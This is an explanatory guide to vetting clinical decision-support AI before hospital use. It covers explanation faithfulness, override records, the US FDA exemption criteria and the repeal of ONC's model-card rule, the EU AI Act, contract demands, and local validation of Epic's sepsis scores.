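# Checking clinical AI decision support before use and recording when physicians override it

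## What decision-support tools show clinicians and who checks them

A clinical decision-support tool is software that gives a clinician a prediction, warning or recommendation about a particular patient. It may warn a pharmacist that two drugs interact, show a nurse a patient's estimated risk of deteriorating overnight, or propose a diagnosis to a physician. Most such tools also show grounds for the output, such as a list of factors, a highlighted patch of an X-ray, a cited guideline or a paragraph of prose. This displayed reasoning can be false, or unrelated to how the software reached its output, even when the output is right.

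These tools are now common in US hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) gives national estimates based on weighted survey answers from 2,203 non-federal acute care hospitals, collected from April to October 2025. About 70% of hospitals used AI to predict inpatients' risks or likely course (the survey's example is a sepsis warning), 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments. The survey listed "clinical decision support" as a separate use, reported by 54%. The figure for AI of any kind was 81%, but that includes billing, scheduling and automatic note-taking, so the 70% is a better guide to how many hospitals show staff predictions about individual patients. The survey counts a hospital as a user whether it runs a tool on one ward or on all of them.

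### Four kinds of tool

The oldest decision-support tools use fixed rules. A committee of pharmacists, for example, might write a rule that interrupts a physician's order for a penicillin if the patient's allergy list contains penicillin. When a chart meets the rule's condition, the software raises an alert showing the rule and the chart entry that triggered it. The reason the physician sees is nearly the same as the condition the software checked, but someone writes the alert's wording separately and may update one without the other.

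A risk score condenses many measurements into one number, usually shown with a list of contributing factors. Epic, the market-leading US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a widely used score for sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes two versions. Version 1 is a regression with fixed coefficients. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so heart rate contributes its weight times its value, and a list of top contributors can be exact. Version 2, which Epic released in November 2022, is a large set of decision trees trained on each hospital's own data, with inputs that include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medications. In a set of trees, the effect of heart rate depends on the other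 inputs, so software has to estimate it. One common method, SHAP, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, point out that such methods show which inputs influenced a prediction most but don't show the associations the model learned.

According to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an earlier Epic sepsis model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That fell to 63% on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion rather than physiology. Another possible explanation is that early sepsis gives any model less evidence to detect. But if the commentary is right, a screen listing a fast pulse and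 a high temperature would describe the patient accurately while omitting the clinician's suspicion that drove the prediction.

Image-reading software takes a scan and returns a finding, such as a suspected bleed, often with a coloured overlay, or heat map, on the region that supposedly influenced the finding most. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about software that processes text, but its point that a heat map is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, and that somebody has to test that claim, also applies to scans. An overlay shows only a location. If it colours the lower left lung, a clinician can't tell from the overlay whether the software responded to a shadow or to the chest drain lying across it.

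The newest kind of tool is a language model that reads the chart and writes its answer in prose, with a rationale. Pan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, imagine a physician who uses one to summarise the history of a breathless outpatient. The summary is fluent, but it leaves out a recent change of medication and combines several unlikely diagnoses into one coherent story. Nothing in the way the model generates a rationale guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer, even though it looks like a fuller explanation than a list of factors. For that reason, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model*, limit their scoring scheme to "expressed clinical reasoning", meaning the quality of what the reader can see.

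### A patient with sepsis and a penicillin allergy

In an invented case, a 68-year-old woman arrives at a hospital with fever, low blood pressure and raised blood lactate, which is often a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. An old note in her record describes anaphylaxis, a severe and sometimes fatal allergic reaction, after penicillin. The hospital's decision-support tool recommends treating her for sepsis with piperacillin-tazobactam, which is a penicillin. Its rationale includes the words "no known allergies". The physician treats her for sepsis but chooses a different antibiotic.

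The tool identified the right illness but recommended the wrong drug, and a reviewer who could only mark the whole recommendation right or wrong could not record that. Risk scores have to be checked across many patients, because a single patient shows very little about whether a score is accurate. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis score had an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. However, its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, was low.

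Clinical accuracy is a separate requirement that the displayed facts, sources and inferences be true to the chart and to medical knowledge. "No known allergies" fails because the chart contains the old note. Jiang and colleagues treat a plausible finding about the patient as an unsupported claim if the record does not document it, but they accept a defensible inference that is properly qualified. By that standard, the phrase would have been a fault even if the record had contained nothing about allergies, since a missing entry does not mean that anyone asked her.

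Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, so an explanation can be faithful and still be wrong about the patient. It is unclear from the case as described whether "no known allergies" was a faithful explanation. Suppose the tool read only the structured allergy list, found it blank, and would have recommended another drug if the list had included penicillin. Then the phrase is false about the woman but accurately describes the tool's reasoning. Or suppose the tool recommends piperacillin-tazobactam for nearly everyone with suspected sepsis, and adds the phrase because such phrases tend to accompany antibiotic choices in its training text. Then the phrase is wrong about both the woman and the tool. The physician sees the same screen in both cases, but someone who enters the allergy in the list and runs the tool again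 can start to tell them apart.

Plausibility, in the same paper, is how convincing the explanation is to people. "No known allergies" is plausible because clinicians read the phrase every day, and one who has not opened the old note has no reason to doubt it.

### How the answers come apart

A tool can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* describes a case in which Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, gave a wrong answer after partly correct medical reasoning, and another in which flawed reasoning led to a correct answer.

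A model can also cite a medically sound reason that did not affect its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) tested a model on a question about a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model based its answer on DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and cited both the abnormal facial features and the heart defect as key concepts. When the researchers removed one concept at a time from the question, the answer changed without the heart defect but not without the jaw and palate findings, which are also part of the syndrome. Across six mostly small or older models and 150 exam questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when removed. Afolabi and colleagues, who removed reasoning steps from questions put to three commercial models, got about 10%. Neither figure directly measures unfaithfulness, because if two findings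 each suffice for a diagnosis, removing one changes nothing, even if the model used both. Still, the figures are low enough that a hospital should not assume a cited reason affected the answer.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) concludes that a score for correctness or completeness cannot also measure faithfulness, because a model can give a correct and complete answer that its stated reasoning did not cause. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that a faithful explanation need not be plausible. For example, if a sepsis alert accurately gave its reason as "a colleague ordered a blood culture", most physicians would consider that a poor reason.

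Jacovi and Goldberg think that even an experienced clinician cannot judge faithfulness by reading the rationale closely. People who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Better decisions by users do not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, though the highlights have no connection to how the system decided. Because any explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample, they would ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs instead of seeking a yes-or-no verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)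 describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose conclusions vary between tasks and models.

Faithfulness did not matter to the 68-year-old woman, whose physician needed only the old note, so clinical accuracy comes first at the bedside. Faithfulness matters more to the hospital, which has to predict what the tool will do with the next patient. If the blank allergy list drove the recommendation, repairing the list protects other patients. Otherwise, the tool will keep recommending the same drug even after staff correct all the hospital's allergy entries.

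### Who checks what

Pan and colleagues propose dividing accountability in proportion to operational control. Developers would answer for the model's design and known limitations, institutions for local validation, workflow and monitoring, and physicians for judgement in the individual case. Regulators would be a fourth party for products within their remit. The paper is a viewpoint based on existing literature and reports no trial of the scheme, but the division matches what each party can see.

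| Who | What they check | In the penicillin case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's design, the data it reads, its known failures | Whether the tool reads old free-text notes or only the allergy list, and whether its documents disclose this |
| Regulator | Whether evidence supports the intended use, for products it reviews | Whether the developer has support for its claims about antibiotic advice |
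| Hospital | Performance on its own patients, fit with its records and workflow, changes over time | Whether local allergy entries reach the tool at all |
| Clinician | This output for this patient | Whether she has sepsis, and whether anything in her record rules out the drug |

These roles can merge. Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of hospitals with predictive AI used at least some self-developed models, but suspect that "self-developed" mostly means a modified commercial product, such as a language model with rewritten instructions. A hospital that modifies a product this way takes on some of the checking that belongs to the developer, perhaps without noticing.

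The parties that check these tools cannot easily replace one another. Pan and colleagues assign checks for algorithmic bias mainly to the institution, because bias emerges only over many patients and individual physicians struggle to detect it case by case. But the hospital cannot find one woman's old note in its averages. A second AI is also a limited check. KCUR's *Doctors are embracing AI in Kansas City hospitals* reports that Saint Luke's Hospital has a second AI agent verify the first one's summary before humans sign off. This may well catch slips in a summary, but agreement between models is weak evidence for either one's reasons. On exam questions, Bolla and colleagues found that pairs of models agreed on the answer about 81% of the time, while the overlap between the concepts they cited averaged 8.8%.

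### From purchase to review

Pan and colleagues want a committee with clinical, informatics, safety and legal members to approve each tool for a specific workflow before any patient is involved. Such a committee could approve the sepsis warning and hold back the antibiotic advice until pharmacists have tested it. In their scheme, the tool may offer information or options, but a physician must select the treatment and attest to the choice.

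Once the tool is live, a clinician decides what to do with each output it displays. An override is a clinician's decision to reject or materially change a displayed recommendation. Pan and colleagues list "accept, modify, or override" as separate acts, but the last two are hard to separate. The physician in the case accepted the diagnosis but replaced the drug. This counts as an override because the replacement may have prevented a second anaphylaxis.

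Pan and colleagues propose escalating a case when the tool's output conflicts with the physician's judgement, and recording the review and rationale in an audit log. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites a 4% rise in mortality for each hour's delay in treating sepsis. A second opinion that delays the first dose could do more harm than good, so in her case it makes sense to treat at once and document afterwards.

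The override record stores what the tool showed, what the clinician did and why. It has to cover cases where the clinician agreed with the tool as well as cases where they disagreed. If the physician had accepted piperacillin-tazobactam because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, investigators would need the exact words on the screen even more than they do now.

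In the last step, days or months later, a reviewer classes the override as appropriate if they judge that the physician's choice was clinically justified by what was known at the time. The reviewer also traces why the tool displayed "no known allergies" when that was false. If the old note never reached the allergy list, the hospital needs to fix its records. If the list was correct, the reviewer reports the fault to the developer.

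## Reading the regulatory status and the developer's documents

A hospital considering a decision-support tool will usually hear early on that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it, or that it doesn't need authorisation. Either statement describes the tool's legal category but doesn't show how well the tool works on that hospital's patients or whether its displayed reasoning is sound. The committee that approves the tool therefore still has to read the evidence.

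US law treats most software with a medical purpose as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some kinds, including some decision support, and FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Developers generally decide for themselves whether a product qualifies and don't have to ask FDA to confirm it. FDA has therefore probably never looked at a tool described as "not a device", so the description doesn't mean that the agency found the tool safe.

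FDA uses enforcement discretion for some other products, which means the software may meet the definition of a device but the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device requirements. A hospital shouldn't assume that FDA has reviewed these products either.

An authorisation is worth more, because FDA has examined evidence for a stated use. But under 510(k), the most common route, the developer only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This need not involve a trial showing that patients do better. The authorisation also covers only the stated use. If FDA authorised a tool to warn of sepsis in adults in emergency departments, it did not review the tool's choice of antibiotics.

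### The four criteria for exemption

Decision-support software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four criteria in the statute:

1. The developer does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. The developer intends it to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as a guideline.
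3. The developer intends it to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. The developer intends it to let that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. In the wording that Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* gives, the professional should not "rely primarily" on the recommendation when deciding about an individual patient.

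Software that reads scans does not qualify for the exemption, however good its heat map is. Neither does software that advises patients or their carers, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The second criterion has become easier to meet. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), FDA used to count only information that clinicians commonly discuss with one another or with patients, but it now also counts information that is relevant to the patient and supported by well-understood, accepted sources.

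All four criteria depend on what the developer intends, which FDA judges largely from the product's design and labelling. A tool therefore does not become a device when a tired resident accepts every recommendation without opening the chart, even though Congress wanted to avoid that kind of reliance. Only the hospital is in a position to notice when clinicians rely on the tool this way.

### A basis that a clinician can review

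Most of what FDA asks developers to disclose falls under the independent-review criterion. It recommends that they state the intended use, the intended users and patients, and the inputs the software needs, and explain in plain language how the algorithm works. The CITI Program, which trains research staff, also lists the data behind the tool, whether those data represent the intended population, the results of clinical validation, and the known limitations. Each output should also come with context, such as missing or unusual inputs and the patient-specific factors used in the logic.

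Following that last request would have helped the woman with the penicillin allergy. If the tool had read only a blank allergy list, a display that followed FDA's advice would have told the physician that the list was empty and that the software had not searched older notes, instead of showing "No known allergies," which hides the missing information.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that FDA kept the disclosure list from its 2022 guidance but now puts much more weight on usability. FDA wants developers to show the details that matter to the decision first and to avoid overloading the reader. This is sensible at the bedside, but it means a hospital can't judge a tool from its screens alone. The committee needs the longer documents from which the developer selected those details.

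None of this tests faithfulness. The "basis" of a recommendation could mean the grounds on which a clinician can justify it, such as a guideline and three findings from the chart, or it could mean whatever caused the software to produce it. The two are nearly the same for a fixed rule but can differ for a language model. FDA's request for the factors used in the logic suggests the causal meaning, but the agency doesn't ask developers to remove a factor and see whether the recommendation changes.

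Congress wanted the clinician to make the decision, and a clinician who can confirm the recommendation from the chart and a guideline has made it, however the software worked. That may be enough for one patient, but it doesn't help the hospital predict what the tool will do with the next one. Displayed reasoning can also be reviewable and still be clinically wrong. The physician could review "no known allergies" by opening the old note and finding that it was false.

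DocNotes' *Clinical decision support* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes the same weakness from the clinician's side. It welcomes the principle that clinicians should understand a recommendation, but expects the quality of explanations to vary and automation bias to persist. A hospital can at least use the criterion in negotiations. A vendor that claims the exemption is claiming that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, so the hospital can fairly ask for every item on FDA's list.

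### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

Under the 2022 guidance, FDA generally regarded software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a set of options. In 2026 FDA added a policy of enforcement discretion, which Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* lists among the main changes. Under this policy, FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But an analysis in the National Law Review notes that FDA hasn't explained how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate.

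The penicillin case shows why that is difficult. Several antibiotic regimens can be suitable for sepsis, so a tool that displays only piperacillin-tazobactam probably doesn't fit the policy. The number of appropriate options also depends on the patient, and a tool that misses an allergy or a failing kidney will get that number wrong.

FDA has also changed how it treats urgency. In 2022, it held that software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the criterion on recommendations. It has since removed most of that language and now considers urgency, along with the degree of automation, under the independent-review criterion. Its reason, according to Mondaq, is that professionals with too little time to consider other information are more prone to automation bias. At least one passage still excludes time-critical software outright, possibly by oversight, according to the National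 Law Review analysis.

It is therefore not entirely certain how the guidance applies to a sepsis tool, though the tool seems more likely to be regulated as a device than exempt. DocNotes interprets the guidance to mean that software that detects sepsis from real-time data is still regulated. If a vendor says its sepsis warning is exempt, the hospital should ask for the reasoning in writing, including how a clinician is supposed to review the basis of an alert in the few minutes before treatment has to start.

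### Model cards in certified record systems

Many hospitals get their tools through the electronic health record, and until now a separate federal rule has given them a standard set of facts about those tools. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies record software. Hospitals need certified software to take part in Medicare's interoperability programme and avoid payment cuts. In January 2024, ONC adopted a certification criterion for "decision support interventions" as part of the HTI-1 rule (ONC, *DSI Resource Guide*, 2024).

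From January 2025, certified software that offered a predictive tool had to make 31 "source attributes" available to its users. People in the field call the resulting document a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rule's repeal, summarises the contents: the tool's developer and funder, its purpose and intended patients, its training data, validation results, known hazards and weak points, and plans for upkeep and monitoring. Developers also had to carry out risk management for these tools.

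The rule had limits that matter when a purchaser reads an old card. It required developers to disclose performance but set no minimum, so a developer could comply by reporting a poor positive predictive value. As DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* notes, the rule covered products that record vendors distributed, so a hospital that bought a tool directly from another company might never have received a card. The disclosures also described the tool as a whole, so they could not show whether its rationale for one patient was true or faithful.

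### The repeal of the model-card rule

ONC proposed removing these requirements on 29 December 2025, in a deregulatory package called HTI-5. It published the final rule removing them on 28 October 2026, and the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026) lists the removed requirements as the duties to support source attributes and to give users access to them, the risk-management duty, and a related duty to keep the information current. ONC kept a requirement to let users give feedback on evidence-based (rule-like) interventions. It dropped the explicit reference to checking for drug-allergy conflicts, but kept medications and allergies among the data that such interventions must support.

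Hospitals also lose some evidence about the record system itself. Developers no longer have to submit plans for testing certified products in real-world use, and they can now attest that they followed safety-focused design practices instead of reporting usability test results.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC gave three reasons for ending the model-card rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The National Coordinator, Tom Keane, said a certification programme should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling." The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, but that figure covers removing 14 certification criteria and revising seven others, so it does not measure the cost of model cards.

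Most of the public comments on the cards opposed removing them. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026) reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support criterion as it was. Other commenters objected that the cards mainly served the people who buy tools, govern their use and investigate safety problems, rather than bedside clinicians. This objection seems right, and ONC's evidence doesn't answer it. The finding that most clinical users ignored the cards came from developers and concerns use during care, so it doesn't show how often hospital committees read a card before approving a tool.

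The appeal to FDA review is also weak for the tools that most need a card, because many decision-support functions inside record systems fall outside FDA's device review. The remaining rule for those functions is the nondiscrimination rule, which requires hospitals, among others, to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A hospital can't easily do this if the vendor won't disclose the inputs.

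ONC's stronger argument is that a mandatory disclosure few people use is still expensive to produce, and hospitals that want the information can ask for it. Commenters replied that hospitals would then have to negotiate for what they used to receive, and that vendors might sell removed functions back to them as premium features. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) quotes ONC's answer that customers probably pay for these functions already and may now see a separate price for each. ONC assumes that developers will invest their savings rather than cut prices.

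Vendors can keep publishing their cards without the requirement, and some probably will. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, HTI-6, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), though it is unclear whether new transparency duties would follow. A hospital signing a contract now should assume it will get only the disclosures it writes into that contract.

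### The European Union's duties on providers and hospitals

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on "providers", who develop a system or put their name on it, and on "deployers", who use it (here, hospitals). The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and it has no general exemption for software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations.

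Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and what could reduce it, foreseeable risks to health, and any planned changes to the system. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups of patients and information about the training data. The provider must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to explain its output, but the Article sets no test of whether the explanation is faithful.

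Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. In the penicillin case, a screen that let the physician accept the sepsis diagnosis but gave her no way to change the antibiotic would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

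Article 26 requires the hospital to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Where the hospital controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. A hospital that gave the tool an allergy list it knew to be incomplete could therefore be at fault even if the software worked as designed. The hospital must also monitor the system, tell the provider about serious incidents, suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and keep the system's logs.

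None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists separately as high-risk. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a sepsis tool that ranks people in a waiting room may face the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. A European hospital could therefore use an older tool for years without receiving the instructions that Article 13 describes, unless it asks for equivalent information.

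### What to demand before signing

Hospitals can use the Model Facts label instead of inventing their own format. DIHI first produced it for a sepsis model called Sepsis Watch. The label now covers the 31 attributes, and its licence lets anyone adapt it. Because a completed label is a summary, the committee should also get the documents it summarises.

| Document | What it should contain | What to check |
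|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The patients, users, setting and decision the tool is for, and the uses the developer advises against | Whether the hospital's planned use matches, including each function separately, such as the sepsis warning and the antibiotic advice |
| Training population | Where and when the data came from, which patients the developer left out, and how it defined the outcome | Whether the hospital's patients and record-keeping are similar |
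| Inputs | Every data field the tool reads, and what it does when one is blank | Whether allergies in old free-text notes reach the tool |
| Validation studies | Full reports, including the tool's version, the sites, positive predictive value and calibration | Who ran the study, and whether predictions came before clinicians already suspected the illness |
| Known failures | Error reports, complaints, corrections, and patient groups in which performance drops | Whether the developer looked for failures or only waited for customers to report them |
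| Version history | Each change to the model, its instructions, its alert threshold or its data sources, with dates | Whether the validation studies tested the version on offer |

The version history deserves more attention than it usually gets. A study of version 1 of Epic's sepsis score, for example, reveals little about version 2. Even a study of version 2 needs careful interpretation, because a hospital that buys the score will get a model trained on its own data, not one of the models that the four health systems in the published validation tested. The vendor of a tool built on a language model may also change the model or its instructions without changing anything the clinician can see.

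The hospital should also ask who paid for the tool and how the vendor earns money from it, which HTI-1 partly covered. Nonalgorithmic gives the example of WISeR, a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve payment before treatment and vendors earn part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the software approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinician review. The pilot concerns payment, not bedside advice, and the figures don't prove that the incentive caused the refusals. Still, a purchaser would want to know about such an arrangement before trusting the tool.

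Documents describe the tool as it was when the developer wrote them, so the contract has to cover testing and later changes. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 attributes a term of the purchase agreement and requiring them again with every model update. The hospital also needs the right to run the tool on its own patients' records before clinicians see any output. That right should include a test copy in which staff can change a patient's chart and rerun the tool, so that they can enter the woman's allergy in the structured list and see whether the antibiotic changes. The contract should let the hospital keep the results and share safety findings with other hospitals, since a vendor that controls publication can keep each customer from learning what the others found.

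The contract clause on changes should give the hospital notice before an update goes live, enough time to repeat the tests, and the option to stay on the old version in the meantime. If notice comes afterwards, the hospital will already be using a tool it has not approved. The clause should list the changes that require notice, including new alert thresholds, rewritten instructions and a replacement underlying model, because a vendor may not regard these as new versions. It should also require the vendor to tell every customer promptly when one of them finds a serious fault.

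A small hospital may not get all of this from the company that supplies its entire record system. It can still leave off any function that the documents don't support, for example by using the sepsis warning without the antibiotic advice.

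## Testing performance on the hospital's own patients

The developer's documents describe how a tool performed elsewhere. Local validation means testing it on the hospital's own patients, data and workflow, ideally before any clinician acts on its output. The NHS's *Planning for local validation and integrating a digital technology*, which advises health services in Great Britain, lists four activities: running the tool on local data, stress-testing it in the local workflow, adjusting its settings, and studying it for longer or in silent mode. The guidance calls this work essential, although the law doesn't require it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that US health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them internally.

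### What the measures mean

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the illness whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends on sensitivity, specificity, and prevalence, the share of tested patients who have the illness.

Suppose a sepsis tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each run it on 10,000 patients.

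| | Hospital where 5% have sepsis | Hospital where 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 500 | 200 |
| True alerts (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| Missed cases | 100 | 40 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 950 | 980 |
| Positive predictive value | 400 ÷ 1,350 = 29.6% | 160 ÷ 1,140 = 14.0% |

The tool is equally good at both hospitals, but at the second one about six of every seven alerts are false. With prevalence p, the general formula is:

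positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) ÷ [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Before testing a tool, a committee can put its hospital's sepsis rate and the vendor's figures into this formula to estimate whether the tool would produce more false alarms than the nurses could handle.

This is only a first estimate, because sensitivity and specificity also change from one hospital to another. In the study of version 2 of Epic's sepsis score at four health systems, the researchers compared sites using the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one. The University of Michigan and Emory Healthcare in Georgia had similar sepsis rates among the patients analysed (4.1% and 3.5%), but 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 25% at Emory. Most of that gap came from specificity, which was 83% at Michigan and 94% at Emory.

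A tool is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. If it gives 200 patients a risk of about 10%, roughly 20 of them should develop sepsis. The area under the curve doesn't detect poor calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If a software error halved every score, the area would stay the same, but every predicted risk would be wrong. A hospital that uses the score only to trigger alerts can compensate by changing the threshold, but clinicians who read the score as a probability would be misled.

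### Fixing the intended use and the outcome

Before any test, the committee has to write down what the tool is for and what counts as a correct output. The tool in the penicillin case needs two definitions. Its sepsis warning might have to identify adults in the emergency department who will meet stated criteria for sepsis within 12 hours. Its antibiotic advice might have to name a regimen that a pharmacist would accept after reading the whole chart.

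A tool can look good or bad depending on the outcome chosen to test it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model on past records from the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, during which the software had calculated a score every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. It identified 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, or 7% of the sepsis cases.

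Singh explained the gap between the two sets of figures in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and removed scores for patients whom the model flagged only after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define sepsis and its onset. The Michigan approach is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy an alert system, because an alert that arrives after a clinician has ordered antibiotics can't speed up treatment.

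Wong also led the four-system study of version 2, in which the researchers ran both versions on the same patients. Version 1 had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. At 60% sensitivity, positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for version 1 and 13% to 26% for version 2. When the researchers counted only scores from before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The 2021 figures are out of date for a hospital buying the model now, but they still matter to organisations using version 1. By Epic's own count in August 2025, there were more than 100 of these, while 95 organisations (731 hospitals) were on version 2.

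The newer study's outcome definition also has a weakness. The definition used Sepsis-3, a standard set of research criteria, and took an order for a culture plus at least two doses of antibiotics as evidence of suspected infection. An untreated patient with sepsis would count as not having it, and a correct alert about that patient would count as false. A hospital can roughly estimate how often this happens by having physicians read a sample of charts that includes untreated patients.

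The committee also has to decide what counts as early. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) proposes comparing the time of the first alert with the time the patient's condition changed and the time clinicians recognised the change. Reviewers can usually place the change in condition only within an interval. Suppose they conclude that a patient developed sepsis between 10:00 and 12:00, and the physician recognised it at 14:00. An alert at 09:30 predicted the sepsis. An alert at 13:00 detected it an hour before the physician did. An alert at 11:00 also came before the physician recognised the sepsis, but reviewers can't tell whether it predicted the sepsis or detected it. An alert at 14:30 came too late to help. The paper also asks for evidence that the alerts did not influence care during the test. If a nurse had seen the 13:00 alert and called the physician, nobody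 could know when the physician would have recognised the sepsis unaided.

### Data feeds and past records

A tool can read only what the hospital's systems send to it. The Coalition for Health AI, a US group of health systems, technology companies and other organisations, published its *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* in 2024. One of the checklist's questions for the stage before a pilot is whether every input will be available when the tool makes its prediction, since some coded diagnoses appear only after the patient has gone home. Another is whether the hospital has considered every place where an input might be stored, since a heart measurement, for example, may exist only in a physician's note. The woman's allergy was also recorded only in a note.

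Staff can check the feeds by comparing each input in a few dozen charts with the value, unit and arrival time that the tool received. Arrival times matter because a record may show when a nurse measured a blood pressure but not when she entered it. If she measured it at 08:00 and entered it at 10:30, a careless test on past records would let the tool use the reading at 08:15, before it could have received it.

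Published figures can also leave out patients whose inputs are missing. Epic advises against relying on version 2's scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. The 60% sensitivity there applies to the remaining 70%, so the tool flagged about 42% of all patients with sepsis in advance. Few tools could usefully warn clinicians about a patient who is septic within an hour of arriving, but a hospital should know how many of its patients are in that group.

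The hospital next runs the tool on past records. It includes every eligible patient from a recent period, gives the tool only the data that existed at each moment, and counts the results. The test patients must be different from those the developer used to build or adjust the tool. This is easy to get wrong with Epic's version 2, which may look better than it is if the hospital tests it on the same records used to train its copy.

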